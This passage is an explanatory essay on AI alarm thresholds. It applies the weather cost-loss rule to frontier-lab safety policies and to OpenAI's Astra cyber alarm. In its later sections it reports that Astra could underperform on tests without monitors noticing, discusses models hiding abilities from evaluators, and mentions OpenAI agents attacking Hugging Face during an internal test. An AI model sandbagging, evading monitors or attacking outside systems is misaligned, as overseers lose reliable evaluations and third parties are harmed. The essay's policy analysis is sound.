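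A more flexible version of the model sets the response rate at q = t^λ, where t is the warning threshold and λ measures how strongly false alarms discourage people from responding. With a cost-loss ratio of 1% and a λ of 0.2, raising the threshold from 1% to 30% increases the response rate from 40% to 79% and cuts average costs by about half.

But this large saving depends on confident forecasts being common. If the average forecast is only 5% and most are lower, the same formula gives a best threshold of about 3%, which reduces costs by about 8% compared with a threshold of 1%. A forecaster who waited for 30% would miss about 98% of the events. Roulston and Smith also found savings of under 5% when confident forecasts were rare and people were very intolerant of false alarms. Warnings of AI catastrophe are probably closer to this case, so the model gives AI forecasters only a weak reason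 to hold back. Like Sawada and colleagues' flood model, it also assumes the loss of attention instead of measuring it.

The sensitive and strict systems from the worked example at the start show how much attention a forecaster would have to lose before the strict system became the better choice. In 1,000 weeks with 10 events, the sensitive system catches 9 events and gives 91 false alarms, while the strict one catches 6 and gives 14 false alarms. The net savings below are in multiples of the cost of one precaution and are calculated on the assumption that the precaution fully protects those who take it.

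| | Sensitive | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Events protected against if 90% respond to both | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Events protected against if 50% respond to the sensitive system and 80% to the strict one | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Net saving at 90%, cost-loss ratio 1 to 100 | 720 | 522 |
| Net saving at 50% and 80%, ratio 1 to 100 | 400 | 464 |
| Net saving at 90%, ratio 1 to 10 | −9 | 36 |

The strict system protects against more events only if the share of people who respond to the sensitive system is less than two-thirds of the share who respond to the strict one. If 80% respond to the strict system, fewer than about 53% would have to respond to the sensitive one.

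The tornado studies have mixed results on whether false alarms reduce the response, and even the survey that found an effect does not support such a steep fall. In that survey, Trainor and colleagues found that the odds of acting were 18% lower for each ten-point increase in the false-alarm ratio. The two systems' ratios are 21 points apart, so a response rate of 80% under the strict system would fall to about 73% under the sensitive one. The sensitive system would still protect against 6.5 events, compared with 4.8 for the strict system.

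The response to AI warnings could fall further than this, but nobody has measured it.

The last row of the table supports the reply to Grace. For people with a ratio of 1 to 10, the sensitive system loses money even if they keep listening. It gives 80 more warnings than the strict system and catches three more events, so each extra warning has about a 4% chance of being real. That is high enough to act on at a ratio of 1 to 100 but not at 1 to 10, so people at 1 to 10 have good reason to ignore the extra warnings even if they trust the forecaster completely.

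### What sets off an alarm at an AI company

Twelve AI companies have published safety policies, most of which compare test results with thresholds for dangerous capabilities, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind differ in how much depends on a test score.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI first runs automated tests, having chosen in advance which scores suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold. A group of senior staff then reviews all the evidence, not just the scores. They can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for evidence that takes longer to gather, such as laboratory studies. The company's leadership can reject their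 recommendation.

OpenAI has two thresholds in each risk area. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it can meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known threat, and "Critical" if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

OpenAI aims for tests with "high precision and high recall", meaning a low false-alarm ratio and a high detection rate. When a test can't achieve both, OpenAI has to choose which to favor, and its framework does not specify how much of one to give up for the other.

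Anthropic used to have fixed safety levels and, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, had committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It replaced this system in February 2026. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes four dangerous capabilities, but Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has one. Instead, it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety. For a model that could help people with basic training make known biological weapons, the argument must show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

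This standard puts the burden of proof on the developer, so an ambiguous test result should count against release. But Anthropic recommends the standard to the whole industry and does not commit to meeting it regardless of what competitors do. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the company's own arguments are good enough.

Google DeepMind (2024) planned "early warning evaluations" that go off as a model approaches a dangerous level, leaving time to prepare. An alarm that goes off before the model is dangerous is therefore working as intended and should not be counted as false. Google DeepMind (2025) says it then assesses the model's capabilities more fully and decides whether the risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a set of "tracked capability levels" in some areas. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework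 v3.1*, a commentary, welcomed these levels but criticised the company for still relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

| Company | What raises the alarm | What follows | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Test scores, then senior staff's judgement | Safeguards before release, or during development if Critical | The safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
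| Anthropic | The company's judgement that a model has one of four capabilities | Filters, access controls and security against theft, among other measures | "A strong argument" for safety |
| Google DeepMind | Tests that go off before a model reaches a critical level | A plan for security and safe deployment | The company judges the risk acceptable |

None of these standards of proof is a probability, so an outsider can't tell whether a company would act at a 1% chance of disaster or wait for 30%.

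### Acting because a danger cannot be ruled out

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model could help someone with basic training make a biological weapon. It had not established that the model could do this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which had taken effect earlier that month, committed the company not to deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

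The cost-loss rule shows why such a sensitive threshold can make sense. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safeguards cost $20 million a year and would prevent an outbreak costing $20 billion. They are worth having if the yearly chance of the outbreak is above 0.1%. If there is a 20% chance that the model has the ability, and a 1% chance that someone would then use it successfully that year, the chance of an outbreak is 0.2%, so the safeguards would be worth paying for even though the model probably lacks the ability.

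Anthropic has to filter conversations, pay people to look for ways around the filters and guard the model against theft. Biologists can lose time when a filter blocks legitimate research, so the company can exempt trusted users from filtering.

A year without a biological attack would not show whether the alarm was correct. A better test would be whether the unfiltered model helps novices with a harmless task that requires similar skills. Meanwhile, the precaution has become permanent. In July 2026 Anthropic promised to maintain or improve the protections. It also planned to extend them to more uses for models that could replace some of the world's few hundred leading weapons specialists.

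OpenAI's alarm in August 2026 had a clearer result, because the company confirmed its concern within a month. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring all the model's work as an agent. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached that level. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

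According to OpenAI's own tests, the alarm about Astra's capability proved correct after 25 days. A rule that required proof before an alarm would have left the model under weaker controls during that time.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the precautions brought "great cost and delays", including a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models. OpenAI's largest planned training run did not restart until 28 August. Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. But OpenAI was also responding to its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra, so the Astra alarm did not cause all of the delays and extra computing.

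OpenAI's precautions also burdened customers. When it released Astra on 3 September, it limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities and warned that safety checks would sometimes stop legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) points out that this includes work by agencies and businesses to repair flaws before attackers find them. A safeguard against cyberattacks can therefore make some attacks easier, and the cost-loss rule should include this harm in C.

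The alarm also went off before OpenAI had decided how to respond. Its framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but it spent several weeks after the alarm working out much of what "adequate" meant, while some work on the model continued. If a company decided on its response beforehand, it would have a harder time choosing safeguards to suit its release date.

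Lowering the alarm threshold also doesn't help detect dangers that nobody is monitoring. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running an internal security test, and OpenAI acknowledges its monitoring did not then cover every internal run in which models used tools. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. If so, extending them to the test would have helped more than lowering a threshold.

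Another weakness of "cannot rule it out" as a threshold is that it may become true of every new model as models improve. OpenAI was already assuming in December 2025 that new models could pose a High cyber risk, as Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*. The safeguards may still be worth having, but people can't use an alarm that goes off for every model to identify the more dangerous ones.

### Separate thresholds for separate actions

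American forecasters issue a tornado watch when conditions favour tornadoes over a wide area, and a warning when they have evidence of one in a particular place. They can issue a watch on weaker evidence because people need only stay alert during one, which takes little effort.

An AI company could do the same by applying the cost-loss rule to each action separately. The figures below are invented. The third column shows how much further loss each action would prevent if the danger were real.

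| Action | Cost | Further loss averted | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | $100,000 | $100 million | 0.1% |
| Confidential notice to government | $1 million | $200 million | 0.5% |
| Stronger safeguards | $20 million | $1 billion | 2% |
| Delayed release | $300 million | $3 billion | 10% |
| Public alarm | $1 billion | $4 billion | 25% |

A public alarm can create a lot of work because thousands of organisations may respond to it. An internal review takes so little work that a worried employee's anonymous report could be enough to start one, and if it finds nothing, few people outside the company need to hear of it.

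Reviews can also make public alarms more accurate. Suppose investigators run a slower second test on each of the sensitive system's 100 warnings. It confirms 8 of the 9 real dangers and wrongly confirms 9 of the 91 false alarms. The public then hears 17 warnings, 9 of them false. This process catches more dangers and raises fewer false alarms than the strict system, but it requires 100 reviews. Tornado forecasters rarely have time for a second test, but an AI company can usually hold a model back while it runs one, as OpenAI did with Astra.

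There are good arguments against having many alarm levels. Nobody can reliably tell a 2% risk of an AI disaster from a 10% one, so the thresholds may look more exact than they are. People may confuse the levels, or learn to ignore the lowest. A company may also use the easy actions to put off the harder ones, ordering one review after another while it prepares to release the model. If the company reports the warning only to the government, the public can't check whether either acted.

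A time limit would help reduce delays. If OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. A company could apply the same principle to slower decisions, for example by automatically delaying a release if reviewers have not cleared the model after 30 days.

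Separate thresholds seem worth having if there are only a few and each leads to a definite action. Anthropic suggests something similar for AI that automates research, with earlier or more easily measured thresholds that would trigger less demanding safeguards. Levels that differ only in how worried a company sounds would mostly add confusion.

### Who should set the thresholds?

Companies now set most of these thresholds themselves, but their costs and losses differ from the public's. Suppose delaying a model costs a company $50 million and would prevent an attack that costs $5 billion in total, of which the company would pay $200 million. If the company counts only its own money, it should delay when the chance of the attack is above 25%. For society as a whole, the threshold is 1%. The company's threshold is higher because it pays for the delay while most of the benefit goes to other people.

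Competition widens the gap. If a rival would probably release a similar model anyway, a delay may prevent only a fifth of the loss. The threshold for delaying then rises fivefold, which would turn the 10% in the earlier table into 50%. Each company could use this reasoning to justify going ahead, even if all of them would prefer a joint delay. OpenAI allows itself to reduce safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but it must announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

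Both companies want outside institutions to have a larger role. Anthropic writes that third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes a national framework and a stronger CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI.

Governments can consider losses that a company would not pay for. But officials may warn too readily, as they may with hurricanes, because the public would blame them for a disaster. They are also slower than a company's own staff and know less about its models.

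One solution is to separate estimating the probability of harm from deciding how much risk is tolerable, as Roulston and Smith recommend for weather. Independent testers would estimate how likely a model is to enable a disaster. An accountable public body would decide which probabilities require which actions, weighing the costs to companies and their customers. The testers would then have no reason to exaggerate or play down a risk to get the decision they wanted. In an emergency, companies would still have to act at once, without waiting for permission.

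### Expiry dates and published reviews

A tornado warning expires in less than an hour, but an AI alarm can stay open indefinitely. A provisional alarm like the one about Astra could expire after, say, 60 days unless the company confirms it or renews it with new evidence. The public would then know when to judge it, and the company could not claim years later that it had been right all along.

Safeguards should not end automatically when an alarm expires, because the company might have run out of time to test the model, or the safeguards themselves might have prevented harm. They should instead have a review date, when the company either justifies keeping them or shows with new tests that it can safely relax them. Without a review, precautions can stay in place out of habit, and biologists may keep losing time to filters that no longer protect anyone.

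After each alarm, the company should publish what it believed, how likely it thought the danger was, what it did, what that cost and what it learned. *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023) says that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond just as well to the next warning.

Anthropic plans to publish a risk report every three to six months. The reports will cover some past decisions to use new models inside the company, including whether those decisions still look reasonable given new information. A similar review of decisions to hold a model back would show whether the company's precautions had been worthwhile.

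Investigators can't calculate a detection rate from alarms alone, because they also need to know about the dangers that the company's tests missed. To calculate a false-alarm rate, they need to know about the harmless models that passed. Companies will want to keep some of these details secret, so outside assessors could check the full record and publish only the totals. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, including METR, that have begun working inside the company, but their job is to assess its models and safeguards, not its record of alarms.

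### What makes AI harder than the weather

The cost-loss rule requires a probability, and nobody has a base rate for AI catastrophes, but the rule can still settle some decisions. If informed estimates of a danger range from 1% to 5%, the invented thresholds above would justify an internal review and a notice to government whichever estimate is right. They would not justify a delayed release or a public alarm. Only the decision about stronger safeguards, with a threshold of 2%, depends on which estimate is right, so more testing would be most useful there.

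Companies also release too few frontier models to learn from experience how often their alarms are right. They could instead give testers a mix of harmless models and models deliberately trained to have a dangerous ability, without telling them which is which. If the testers found 45 of 50 dangerous models and wrongly flagged 5 of 50 harmless ones, the detection rate would be 90% and the false-alarm rate 10%. These rates might not hold for the next generation of models, but they would be better than having no estimate.

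Unlike a storm, an AI model may be able to tell that someone is testing it and hide what it can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed Astra to underperform on tests, it could do so without its monitors noticing. In ordinary tests, though, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate security restrictions.

Even a small chance of hidden abilities makes a good test result less reassuring. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it passes a test with the detection and false-alarm rates just given, that chance falls to about 3%. If half of all dangerous models can pass by hiding their abilities, the detection rate falls to 45%, and the chance that a model is dangerous after passing is 13%. A company with a threshold of 5% could release the model in the first case but not in the second. OpenAI allows for this by treating test results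 as a lower bound on what a model can do, and by using a cautious upper estimate if it suspects that a model is hiding abilities.

The rule also gives strange results when the possible loss is enormous. If a $300 million delay could prevent a loss of $300 trillion, the threshold is a probability of one in a million. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-million danger from one that is a hundred times less likely, and under the rule, an imagined catastrophe can justify almost any precaution if it is large enough. Delay may also be dangerous. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of AI development.

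A company therefore needs some minimum evidence before it applies the rule to an extreme loss. OpenAI requires, among other things, a plausible way for AI to cause the harm and a way to measure the relevant ability. These requirements stop pure speculation from setting off an alarm, but they could also exclude a real danger that nobody can measure yet, so OpenAI continues to study such dangers without giving them formal thresholds.

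An AI company may not be able to adjust its alarm threshold after a catastrophe the way weather forecasters can after a bad season, so it has to learn from smaller incidents. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI tested whether its safeguards would have stopped it. Investigators could also replay the records of such incidents, together with thousands of harmless runs, at several thresholds. That would show how early the alarm would have sounded at each threshold and how many harmless runs it would have interrupted.
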